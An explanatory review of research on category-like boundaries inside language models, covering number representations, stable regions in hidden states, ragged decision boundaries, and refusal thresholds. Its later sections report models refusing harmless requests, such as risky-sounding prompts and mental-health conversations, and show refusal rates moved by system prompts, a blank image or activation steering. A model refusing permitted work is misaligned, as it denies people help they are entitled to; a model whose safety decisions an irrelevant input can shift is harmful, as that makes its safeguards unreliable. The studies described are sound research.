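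### The most warped layers had little effect on answers

To test whether the warping affects a model's answers, Cacioli steered the instruction-tuned Llama along the direction between the two categories while it judged which of two numbers was larger, and measured how much the gap between the logits of the two answers changed.

| Layer | Change from category vector | Average change from random vectors |
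|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The vector had its largest effect at layer 5, where the warping was still forming, and very little effect in the middle and later layers, where the warping was strongest. It widened the gap at layer 5 but narrowed it at layer 8. Even at layer 5, the change was modest compared with the usual gap of about 8. In the companion study, vectors along the direction of numerical size had a similar pattern of effects. In Llama, they had 4.1 times the effect of random vectors at layer 5 but only 1.2 times at layer 23. Cacioli warns researchers not to assume that the layer with the clearest structure is the one that most affects the model's behaviour.

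The warning is sound, but the experiment's results could have other explanations. A direction that separates 4 to 9 from 10 to 20 also separates small numbers from large ones, so the effect at layer 5 may come from size rather than category. And a change in a late layer may come too late, after the model has used the numbers to prepare its answer. Yuchi and colleagues suspect something similar. In their models, the quality of probes on the first three layers was closely related to the accuracy of the answers, although probes on later layers were much more accurate.

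Yadav's informal blog post *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line* (2026) describes removing the directions related to digit count from every layer of a small Qwen model. The model's accuracy at comparing numbers stayed at 90 per cent when they were similar in length but was 62 per cent when their lengths differed. The pattern was less clear in a larger Qwen model. This is weak evidence that digit count matters to such comparisons. It is compatible with Cacioli's result because Yadav also changed the early layers.

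### Does a response to spelling count as categorical perception?

Cacioli could not test four of the planned hypotheses, mainly because the models that could compare the numbers made almost no errors. These hypotheses concerned a peak in d′ at the boundary, discrimination better than the names alone would predict, and two measures of how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Most models also lacked the clean identification curve needed to predict discrimination from the names.

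In five of the six models, the gap between the logits was larger for pairs that crossed the boundary than for equally distant pairs that did not. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the gap averaged 8.4 for pairs that crossed and 7.8 for pairs that did not, which correspond to error probabilities of roughly 0.02 and 0.04 per cent. But there was no difference for the closest pairs, where categorical perception should help most. A number with more digits is always larger, so a model can compare pairs that cross the boundary by digit count alone. The larger gap may reflect that shortcut rather than finer discrimination.

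Harder comparisons would leave room for errors. Cacioli suggests mixing words and digits, as in "nine or 12". Mixing units of measurement would also work. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and found that accuracy fell sharply when the two were nearly equal. For such pairs of lengths, the true difference explained only 2 per cent of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences, while simple cues based only on which number and which unit was larger explained 76 per cent. Such a task could produce enough errors to measure d′, but experimenters would have to separate the effect of these cues from any effect of the boundary.

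Cacioli responds to the missing tests by arguing that naming and discrimination are sufficient but not necessary signs of categorical perception. Because researchers can measure a network's hidden states directly, Cacioli counts warping at a boundary, by itself, as evidence of categorical structure.

This is a reasonable argument for studying warping, but a weaker one for calling it categorical perception. Warping can come from how the input is coded, just as the chinchillas' hearing may have produced peaks without speech categories. By the definition used here, none of the six models showed categorical perception, although Gemma and Qwen showed two of its signs. "Warping at a digit boundary" describes the finding without implying that the models treat one-digit and two-digit numbers as categories.

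### Boundaries that arithmetic requires

Some number boundaries come from the calculation and not from the spelling. When a model writes a sum from left to right, it has to decide what to carry into each column before it has written the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They added up the digits in each column to the right and combined the totals into one value:

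Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column, r₂ the total of the one after it, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. If only two columns follow, with totals of 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

In the last layer, the hidden states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write. Between neighbouring clusters they changed smoothly with Φ, and most errors lay in the sparse zones between clusters. Wen and colleagues therefore propose that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and then converts it to a whole number, and that this conversion makes the answer change abruptly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A Φ of 0.5 then almost always gives the correct digit, but when Φ is 0.95 the estimate crosses the threshold at 1 about 31 per cent of the time and produces a digit that is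 one too high.

Larger models make similar errors. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Carrying errors clustered where the next column added up to 9 or 10, either side of the threshold for carrying. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which matches the three-digit groups its tokeniser makes.

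The threshold account does not extend to all arithmetic. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the last digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one. An estimate that crosses a neighbouring threshold would instead turn a 6 into a 5 or a 7. Errors of one were more common in digits further to the left, where carrying matters more.

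## Regions of hidden states where the output barely changes

Written text rarely varies continuously, but researchers can create a continuous series of hidden states inside a language model. They take the hidden states that two prompts produce in an early layer, insert mixtures of the two in varying proportions, and measure how the output changes. Often the output hardly changes at first, then changes quickly around the middle of the series, and then hardly changes again. The parts of the series where it hardly changes lie in stable regions, where small changes to the hidden state barely affect the output. Some authors call these regions plateaus or basins.

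### Mixing two hidden states

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) began with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's most probable next word is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second.

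The model reads both prompts, and the researchers save each prompt's hidden state at the last word after the first layer. Call these A and B. They belong to the residual stream, the running hidden state that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The researchers then run the first prompt again, but replace A with

A + α(B − A)

The number α takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so the inserted hidden state moves in a straight line from A to B. The remaining layers turn it into a final hidden state, F, and the researchers measure how far F has moved from its normal value:

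d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

They divide d(α) by d(1) so that every curve runs from 0 to 1. A straight line means the output changed at the same rate throughout, without a boundary. A curve that is flat, then steep, then flat means A and B lie in two stable regions with a boundary between them. The steepest slope is a simple measure of sharpness. It is 1 for a straight line, and at least 9 if nine tenths of the change happens within one tenth of the series.

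It matters that d(α) uses the final hidden state rather than the probabilities, because a curve based on the probabilities can look like a step even when no layers remain that could create a boundary. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found such a curve in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They changed hidden states evenly in the last layer, directly before the readout, and measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

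The straight path can also distort the result, because the hidden state's direction changes fastest where the path passes closest to the origin, as in the earlier example with cosine distance. If A and B are equally long and at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end. Most transformers rescale hidden states before using them, so this uneven change in direction could bend the curve on its own. But it can't explain the sharpest jumps, because untrained models gave almost straight lines. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) also reports jumps when the hidden state was rotated at a constant rate.

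Dividing by d(1) also hides the size of the change. Two prompts can give a straight line whether their outputs are nearly identical or very different.

### Sharper boundaries with size and training

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They used three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The typical curve was flat, then steep, then flat again, and it was steeper in the larger models. They also tested versions of the OLMo models saved during training. With random weights the curves were close to straight, and they became sharper as training went on, although those of the smaller model stopped sharpening earlier.

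The steepest slope could rise because more pairs of passages have a boundary between them or because each boundary is sharper. The researchers investigated this by mapping flat slices of the hidden-state space, each passing through the hidden states of three prompts. They coloured every point by how closely its output resembled those of the three prompts. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, solid patches appeared and the borders between them narrowed. In some slices a patch seemed to split in two, so both causes may contribute.

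The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they did not explain why. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found stable regions in Gemma-2-9B. The exception may therefore apply only to some Gemma models or to one experimental setup.

Pairs of prompts with similar meanings gave nearly straight lines in the smallest Qwen2 model. One pair ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and another in "breathtaking" and "spectacular". Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a region. The contrast with dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. For the dissimilar pairs, the difference between the logits of the two predicted words followed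 much the same curve as d(α), so the jump corresponds to a change in what the model predicts.

Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces that make up many networks. A network whose units replace negative values with zero is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so each combination of active and inactive units defines one linear piece. In the last layer of the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of units changed sign between A and B, while d(α) usually showed a single boundary. This count is a lower bound on the number of switches, because it covers only one layer and misses units that switched and switched back.

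The two kinds of structure may still be connected. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that units in GPT-2 Large switched at a moderately higher rate at the boundary than elsewhere on the path, so a boundary may be where many small bends add up.

### How the layers build a boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the curve after every layer of GPT-2 Large. The flat parts became flatter and the boundary sharper from one layer to the next. They then varied both the layer where they inserted the mixtures and the layer where they measured the result. The number of layers between the two mattered most, although early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones.

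Layers that each have a weak effect can together produce a sharp boundary. Suppose that positions on the path run from 0 at A to 1 at B, and that each layer moves a hidden state from position x to 3x² − 2x³. One layer leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and stretches the space around the midpoint by a factor of only 1.5. After five layers the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and after ten it is about 58. A hidden state that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer and to 0.03 after five.

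In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's hidden state separately. To find out which creates the boundary, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of one at its average over the whole series, so that only the other could respond to the change. Fixing attention made little difference, but fixing the MLPs removed the flat regions completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive to small changes at the boundary. A version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales hidden states, gave almost the same curves. But that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 model, and one trained without the step from the start might behave differently.

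The result for attention may not apply to changes earlier in the prompt. The experiment changes only the last token, so the earlier tokens supply the same information throughout. When a user changes a word near the start of a prompt, attention has to carry the difference to the end.

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, give attention a larger role. They blocked the information that attention brings from other tokens, starting at a chosen layer of a GPT-style model and continuing through the later layers. Predictions generally changed less when the blocking started later. They suggest that attention first selects a region and that the MLPs then stabilise the hidden state within it. They also caution against taking the word "basin" too literally. A physical system in a basin of attraction keeps moving toward a resting point under one fixed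 rule, whereas a transformer applies a different function in each layer and stops after the last one.

### Regions as a protection against noise

Researchers began looking for stable regions because of a theory about noise in hidden states. Language models seem to represent more features, such as the language of a text or the gender of a person in it, than a hidden state has dimensions. According to the theory of superposition, each feature has its own direction. So many directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so an active feature also slightly activates others. If the model computes with such features, these small errors would build up from layer to layer unless something removed them. A model that corrects these errors should be insensitive to small random changes in its hidden states.

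Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated hidden states of the smallest GPT-2 model in random directions without changing their length. When the hidden state came from real text, the next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated hidden states did not show this pattern. They measured the change with KL divergence, which may have exaggerated the flatness, but Giglemiani and colleagues compared final hidden states instead and again found the flattest regions around real text. These regions still sloped gently, so small changes to a hidden state had a small effect.

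This is weak evidence for superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that there may be trivial explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly when given hidden states unlike any that text produces. In a comment published with their report, a reader adds that any model that works well has to treat slightly different inputs alike, whether or not it uses superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction, that the output should respond more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. This follows because error correction has to remove noise but preserve real features. To estimate a feature's direction, they averaged the difference between hidden states for matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then measured how far they had to turn a hidden state along each of two feature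 directions, and along mixtures of them, before the output changed by a set amount.

Let x and y be the parts of a change along the two directions, each divided by the change that is enough on its own. The researchers fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle and only the total size of the change matters. If p is larger, a change that mixes two directions has to be larger than a change along one direction to reach the curve. An equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

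The median p was 2.30 across 318 pairs of features in Gemma-2-9B, and also above 2 in five other models. Random directions gave 2.02, as did averaged differences between unrelated texts, which are a stronger control because they have the same statistics as real hidden states. When the researchers gradually turned the feature directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The effect is consistent but small. With a p of 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5 per cent larger. The researchers argue that their estimated directions only roughly match the model's real features, which would lower p. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions that were slightly off. The true effect in language models could therefore be larger, but nobody knows their exact features.

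A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They accept that their main result could instead arise because the model pulls unusual hidden states back toward those that text normally produces, without treating individual features specially.

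There is also evidence of correction when models run normally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that layers correct part of the preceding layer's output in five of seven major families of open models. The effect arose during pre-training and was strongest on punctuation and numbers. The researchers suggest that a layer outputs several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. This kind of correction is different from removing random noise.

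### Barriers between hidden states from real text

If the model pulls hidden states toward those that real text produces, the space around them should differ from the space around artificial ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested this with circles. They chose a hidden state x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and moved along

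γ(θ) = x cos θ + |x| u sin θ

The angle θ runs once around the circle, and every point on the circle has the same length as x. The researchers passed the circle through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The layers stretch the space where the output moves fast and compress it where the output moves slowly. Straight lines had worked poorly because they led to very long hidden states, which the layers hardly change relative to their length.

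The researchers drew a circle through two hidden states to study the space between them. When the hidden states came from real text, the output changed slowly near each one and quickly in between. This fast change forms a barrier between two stable regions. The researchers then made artificial hidden states with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and made others by shuffling the values of each coordinate among the real hidden states. Pairs of these artificial states generally lay in one shared region without a barrier.

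The height of the barrier was enough to tell real pairs from artificial ones. Across Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.938 to 0.996. This is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference appeared only over several layers. In a single layer, the speeds around real and artificial hidden states looked much alike, which fits the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

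The lengths of the hidden states were a further sign of correction. Real hidden states usually grow somewhat longer in each layer, but the artificial ones often shrank at first, then came closer to the normal growth rate as they passed through more layers. This suggests that the model moves them toward a more usual part of the space, though they may still not represent anything sensible.

### Steering from one region to another

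If stable regions affect behaviour, moving a hidden state into another region should change what the model does. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with languages. They averaged the hidden states for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, then mapped the space along the differences between these averages. The maps showed three separate regions of low stretching, and hidden states from each language fell into the matching region. The English region was by far the largest, probably because English dominates the training data.

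Adding the vector from the English average to the Chinese one often makes the model continue an English text in Chinese. The strength is hard to choose because too small a vector leaves the hidden state in the English region and too large a vector may carry it past the Chinese one. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength for each token so that the hidden state landed at the point in the neighbouring region where the output changed most slowly. They compared this with a fixed strength on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows the language of the model's most probable next token, in per cent. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, do not belong to one language.

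| Strength of steering | Not Chinese: Wikipedia | Not Chinese: other pages | Chinese: Wikipedia | Chinese: other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, full difference between averages | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adjusted to the region | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

Most of the improvement over the first row came from ordinary tuning. On Wikipedia, adjusting the strength to the region closed only about a tenth of the remaining gap to the lowest possible share of non-Chinese tokens. It closed over a third on other pages, where the tuned strength was applied to text unlike the text used for tuning. The position of a region is therefore useful for deciding how far to steer. But the comparison did not include other methods that adjust the strength for each token, so some of the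 benefit may come from per-token adjustment in general rather than from using the region.

In a separate experiment, moving a single hidden state was enough to make a Llama chat model refuse a harmless request.

### Paths that real text may never take

A mixture of two hidden states may be a state that no text produces. A sudden change in output between the two could then be due to passing through such states, and a user might never encounter it.

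Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. When the researchers inserted hidden states from a straight line between two averages, which cuts across the loop, the probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and in some tasks unrelated tokens became more probable than any of the expected answers. When they instead used hidden states from a smooth curve through the averages, the probability passed from each day to the next in order.

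They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. In all four tasks, the straight path led to outputs that were, on average, 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones. The choice of path can therefore cause part of the abruptness in an interpolation experiment.

The answer still has to change from Monday to Tuesday somewhere along the curve, so the curve does not remove every boundary. Its points between the averages are also estimates, not hidden states from real questions. Words such as "very" and "in" have no ordered series of words between them for a curve to follow. A continuum of real inputs, where one exists, is a better test of a category boundary. The regions matter for steering, which deliberately creates unusual hidden states, even if ordinary text never leads across the space between them.

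### Concepts or next tokens

Error correction and category boundaries are compatible explanations, because a network that pulls noisy hidden states toward several separate targets also warps the space, compressing it around each target and stretching it in between. Anderson's 1977 network worked similarly, with noisy inputs settling into one of two prototypes.

The two explanations predict different boundary locations. If the model only corrects errors, by moving each hidden state to the nearest normal one, the boundary should lie about halfway between A and B, whatever they represent. A category boundary should lie where the category changes, which may be much closer to one end. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from one real hidden state to another in 100 steps, the sharpest change came at step 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 7 steps. The average would be near the middle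 under either explanation, because either hidden state can be the starting point, but the narrow spread fits error correction better. The large English region fits categories better, because moving to the nearest target does not explain why one language takes up so much more of the space.

If the regions do represent categories, the categories may be tokens rather than concepts. Janiak and colleagues compared pairs of passages from the smallest Qwen2 model by their steepest slope. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and those with a slope above 10 had different ones. The researchers count this as support for a link with meaning, but one of the nearly straight pairs had passages ending in "Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", which share a last word but not a topic. After only one layer, the hidden state probably still depends mostly on the current token, so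 two passages with the same last token would have hidden states close together, and almost any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short distance.

The pairs ending in "mist" and "dust" are better evidence for meaning, because they gave nearly straight lines despite their different last words. But similar words also tend to have similar continuations, so the regions could instead reflect the predicted next token. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, prove that the readout divides the space of final hidden states into one flat-sided cell for each token in the vocabulary. If the earlier layers gradually move hidden states toward the right cells, the boundaries between stable regions should fall where the predicted token changes, much as efficient coding theory suggests for warping.

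The language regions are larger than the region of any single token, which suggests some broader organisation. But this evidence is inconclusive, because a text's language also determines which tokens are likely to come next, and Finlayson and colleagues judged the steering by the script of the next token. Models may also differ. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that hidden states clustered mainly by type of token in Gemma-2-2B and more by meaning in Llama-3.1-8B.

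## Small changes in a prompt that flip an answer or a refusal

Most users of a language model can change its prompt but not its hidden states, and small changes to the prompt sometimes flip an answer or turn it into a refusal. When this happens, the prompt has crossed a decision boundary, the surface in the model's input space where its most probable answer changes. Three properties of a boundary are easy to confuse: where it lies, how steeply the probability of an answer changes across it, and how ragged it is. Near a ragged boundary, the answer switches back and forth several times as the prompt changes, instead of once.

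Suppose ten inputs run in order from a clear A to a clear B, and the correct answer changes after the fifth. Three models answer as follows:

| Boundary | Answers | Correct | Neighbouring pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right place | AAAAABBBBB | 10 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Shifted | AAAAAAABBB | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Ragged | AAABABBABB | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 |

The shifted and ragged models have the same accuracy. Moving the boundary two steps would correct the shifted model completely, but no such move would correct the ragged one.

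Correcting a model's answers can require more than shifting the boundary between labels, even when that boundary is smooth. Many correction methods estimate how strongly the model favours each label and compensate for that bias, which shifts the boundary. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a model is right only 30 per cent of the time because it largely reverses the two labels. Shifting the boundary raises accuracy to 50 per cent, while a method that can also swap the two sides raises it to 80 per cent.

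The steepness of a boundary is hard to judge from an ordinary test set. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports tests of three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether prompts were safe. The original models and versions trained with reinforcement learning gave most of their answers a probability near 1. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers spread the probabilities out. Probabilities near 1 may mean that the boundary is steep, or that it is shallow and the test questions lie far from it. Only a series of inputs that crosses the boundary can distinguish these cases.

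Nobody can map the whole boundary for free-text replies. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) explains that mapping it would require comparing every possible reply with every other. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token replies and about 5 × 10⁹⁹ pairs to compare. Researchers therefore limit the model to a one-token answer or use a judge, usually another language model, to sort its replies into a few kinds.

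### Patchy boundaries learned from examples

A language model can learn a classification task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) mapped where a model's answers switch from one label to another after it learns this way. Each example was a point, written as two numbers, with one of two labels. In some tasks a straight line separated the labels, and in others one label surrounded the other or the two formed interlocking crescents. For each map, the model read the examples and then labelled all 2,500 points on a 50 by 50 grid, each in a separate question.

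The researchers tested models ranging from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. With 128 examples, every model left patches of one answer inside the area of the other, even when a straight line separated the labels. Standard classifiers trained on such points drew smooth boundaries. More examples made the language models more accurate, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved about as fast as the standard classifiers. But in maps from another Llama model, the patches remained as the number of examples rose from 8 to 256. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their boundaries were no smoother.

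Details that should not matter moved the boundaries. Shuffling the same 32 examples into five different orders gave five different maps. Swapping the label names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions. Storing the model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8 changed the answers mainly where the two labels had been about equally probable.

The effect of number precision suggests that a boundary's steepness is linked to its raggedness. Let z be the logit of one label minus that of the other, and suppose small irregularities raise or lower z by up to 0.3. If z otherwise rises by 0.1 per step, the answer can switch back and forth for about three steps on either side of the boundary. If z rises by 2 per step, the same irregularities can hardly ever cause an extra switch. Disturbances too small to show at a steep boundary can therefore make a shallow one look ragged.

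Training Llama 3 8B on the 128 examples did not smooth its boundary, but training it on 1,000 other synthetic classification tasks did. The boundary became smoother when the researchers trained the attention layers or the token embeddings than when they trained only the readout, which suggests that much of the raggedness arises before the readout. The way the numbers are written may contribute, since 1.99 and 2.00 are close in value but share no digits, though the researchers did not test this separately.

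*In-context classification* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on a much simpler attention model. In that model, longer prompts reduce the noise from having few examples, while training on more tasks removes a distortion from having learned too few tasks. This fits the finding that extra examples raised accuracy without removing the patches, while training on many tasks smoothed them. However, the theory describes errors in the logits and does not predict patches.

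GPT-4o was the most capable model that Zhao and colleagues mapped, so their maps are limited evidence of how ragged the boundaries of current models are. A newer analysis, *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), measures raggedness by the share of neighbouring grid cells with different answers and the number of separate regions. It maps the hidden states around a point where two next tokens are almost tied. Even microscopic changes there flipped the answer, and the regions were highly fragmented. But the researchers created this near-tie on purpose, so we can't infer how often ordinary prompts come so close to one.

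### Sudden shifts as examples accumulate

Adding examples to a prompt can also change a model's behaviour abruptly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain statements. Before the question, they included up to 128 similar questions with the answers a particular persona would give, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the probability of the persona's answer barely changed at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off.

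The researchers explain this as a gradual accumulation of evidence. If N is the number of examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona's answer is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting value, which is negative for an unlikely persona, γ is the strength of the evidence and α makes each further example count for less. The probability then follows from the same S-shaped formula that a two-answer readout uses. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the values are:

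| Examples | Log odds | Probability of persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 |

Steering adds a constant to the log odds. If it adds 2, the model in this case switches at 16 examples instead of 36. A few more examples or a little steering can therefore have almost no effect far from the switching point and a large effect close to it.

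On data not used for fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the model's own, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. The formula also worked when the examples used the wrong names for positive, neutral and negative sentences, so that the model had to learn the new meanings. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, so an individual prompt may behave less regularly. They also tested only small open models.

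In this account, evidence builds up smoothly, and the S-shaped formula turns that buildup into an abrupt change in probability. The good fit doesn't prove that the model combines evidence this way, because other processes could produce equally smooth log odds. But it does mean that the sudden shift is only weak evidence of a jump in the hidden states.

### Separating requests and being ready to refuse

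Refusal can also have a boundary, and signal detection theory separates two reasons why a model may refuse more often. It may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or readier to refuse both. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In these formulas, z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.64. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. The criterion, c, is 0 when the model makes both kinds of error equally often and negative when it leans towards refusing. Consider two models:

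| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Model B | 99% | 20% | 3.17 | −0.74 |

Model B separates harmful from harmless requests about as well as model A but refuses more readily, so it would seem safer to someone who looked only at harmful requests. If model A kept its d′ but moved its criterion until it refused 20 per cent of harmless requests, it would refuse 99.3 per cent of harmful ones, slightly more than model B.

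Both d′ and c depend on the requests used in the test. Telling obvious crimes from cooking questions is easier than telling apart two requests about the same medicine, so the same model has a higher d′ on the first set. Researchers can compare d′ and c across models, or across versions of a prompt, only when they use the same requests for all of them.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the same requests while changing the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the user's request. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each in vague and more explicit versions, and tested 13 models. Discriminability (d′) differed greatly between models. After allowing for other factors, the kind of system prompt explained 29 per cent of the remaining variation in the criterion, which measures response bias,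 but only 8 per cent of the remaining variation in d′.

All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritise answering. The average criterion was 0.30 with the first instruction and 0.55 with the second. For a model with a d′ of 2.35, switching from the second instruction to the first would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 73 to 81 per cent and refusals of safe ones from 4 to 7 per cent. More explicit instructions also made models readier to refuse without reliably improving d′. The evidence comes mainly from ten open models, because the three commercial ones received only 28 to 30 requests each.

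Adding a blank image to a prompt can shift a model's threshold for refusing. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. The threshold shifted clearly in 17 settings, with models refusing more readily in ten and less readily in seven. In 14 settings, refusals changed clearly for both harmless and harmful requests, and the two always rose or fell together.

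With the image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent for harmless requests and from 90.1 to 96.8 per cent for harmful ones. By the formulas, its criterion fell from −0.52 to −1.25 and its d′ from 1.54 to 1.21. In one of the settings where the model became less ready to refuse, refusals fell from 20.9 to 4.8 per cent for harmless requests and from 61.8 to 29.3 per cent for harmful ones. The criterion rose from 0.26 to 1.11, but d′ stayed at about 1.1. Across all 22 settings, d′ fell in 8, rose in 3 and did not clearly change in 11.

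An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the blank image, but neutral text of the same length mostly did not. In most settings the image came after the request. Because these models process input from left to right, the image could not affect the hidden states at the request. Refusals still changed, so the image must have acted on later steps, between processing the request and selecting a response. This is direct evidence that refusals can change while a model's representation of the request stays the same.

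Steering produces a similar trade-off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing hidden states towards refusal raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests across the whole range of strengths. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed as the push grew stronger.

### Repeating and rewording a request

A model can also change its decision when the request stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one label.

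Counting any departure in 20 replies makes a model look less stable than it is, because even rare departures show up. If a model departs from its usual decision 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one departure in 20 replies is 33 per cent. Counting only prompts whose most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies gives 7 to 12 per cent.

Labels changed more often at a higher sampling temperature. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts changed label across the five seeds. Larsen attributes these changes to small differences in computer arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. At temperature 1, the figure was 13 to 24 per cent. Stability also varied with the content of the request. For prompts about copyrighted text, the most common label covered only 57 per cent of replies on average, compared with 99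 per cent for prompts about self-harm. Larsen suggests that decisions are least stable where the harm is ambiguous.

Some refusals by newer models are rare but repeatable. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and that both refused the same conversations again on a second attempt. None of the 18 other models refused any. The two Claude models refused different conversations, so models from one company need not share a boundary. The refusals were empty replies with a refusal code, so a separate safeguard may have produced them rather than the models.

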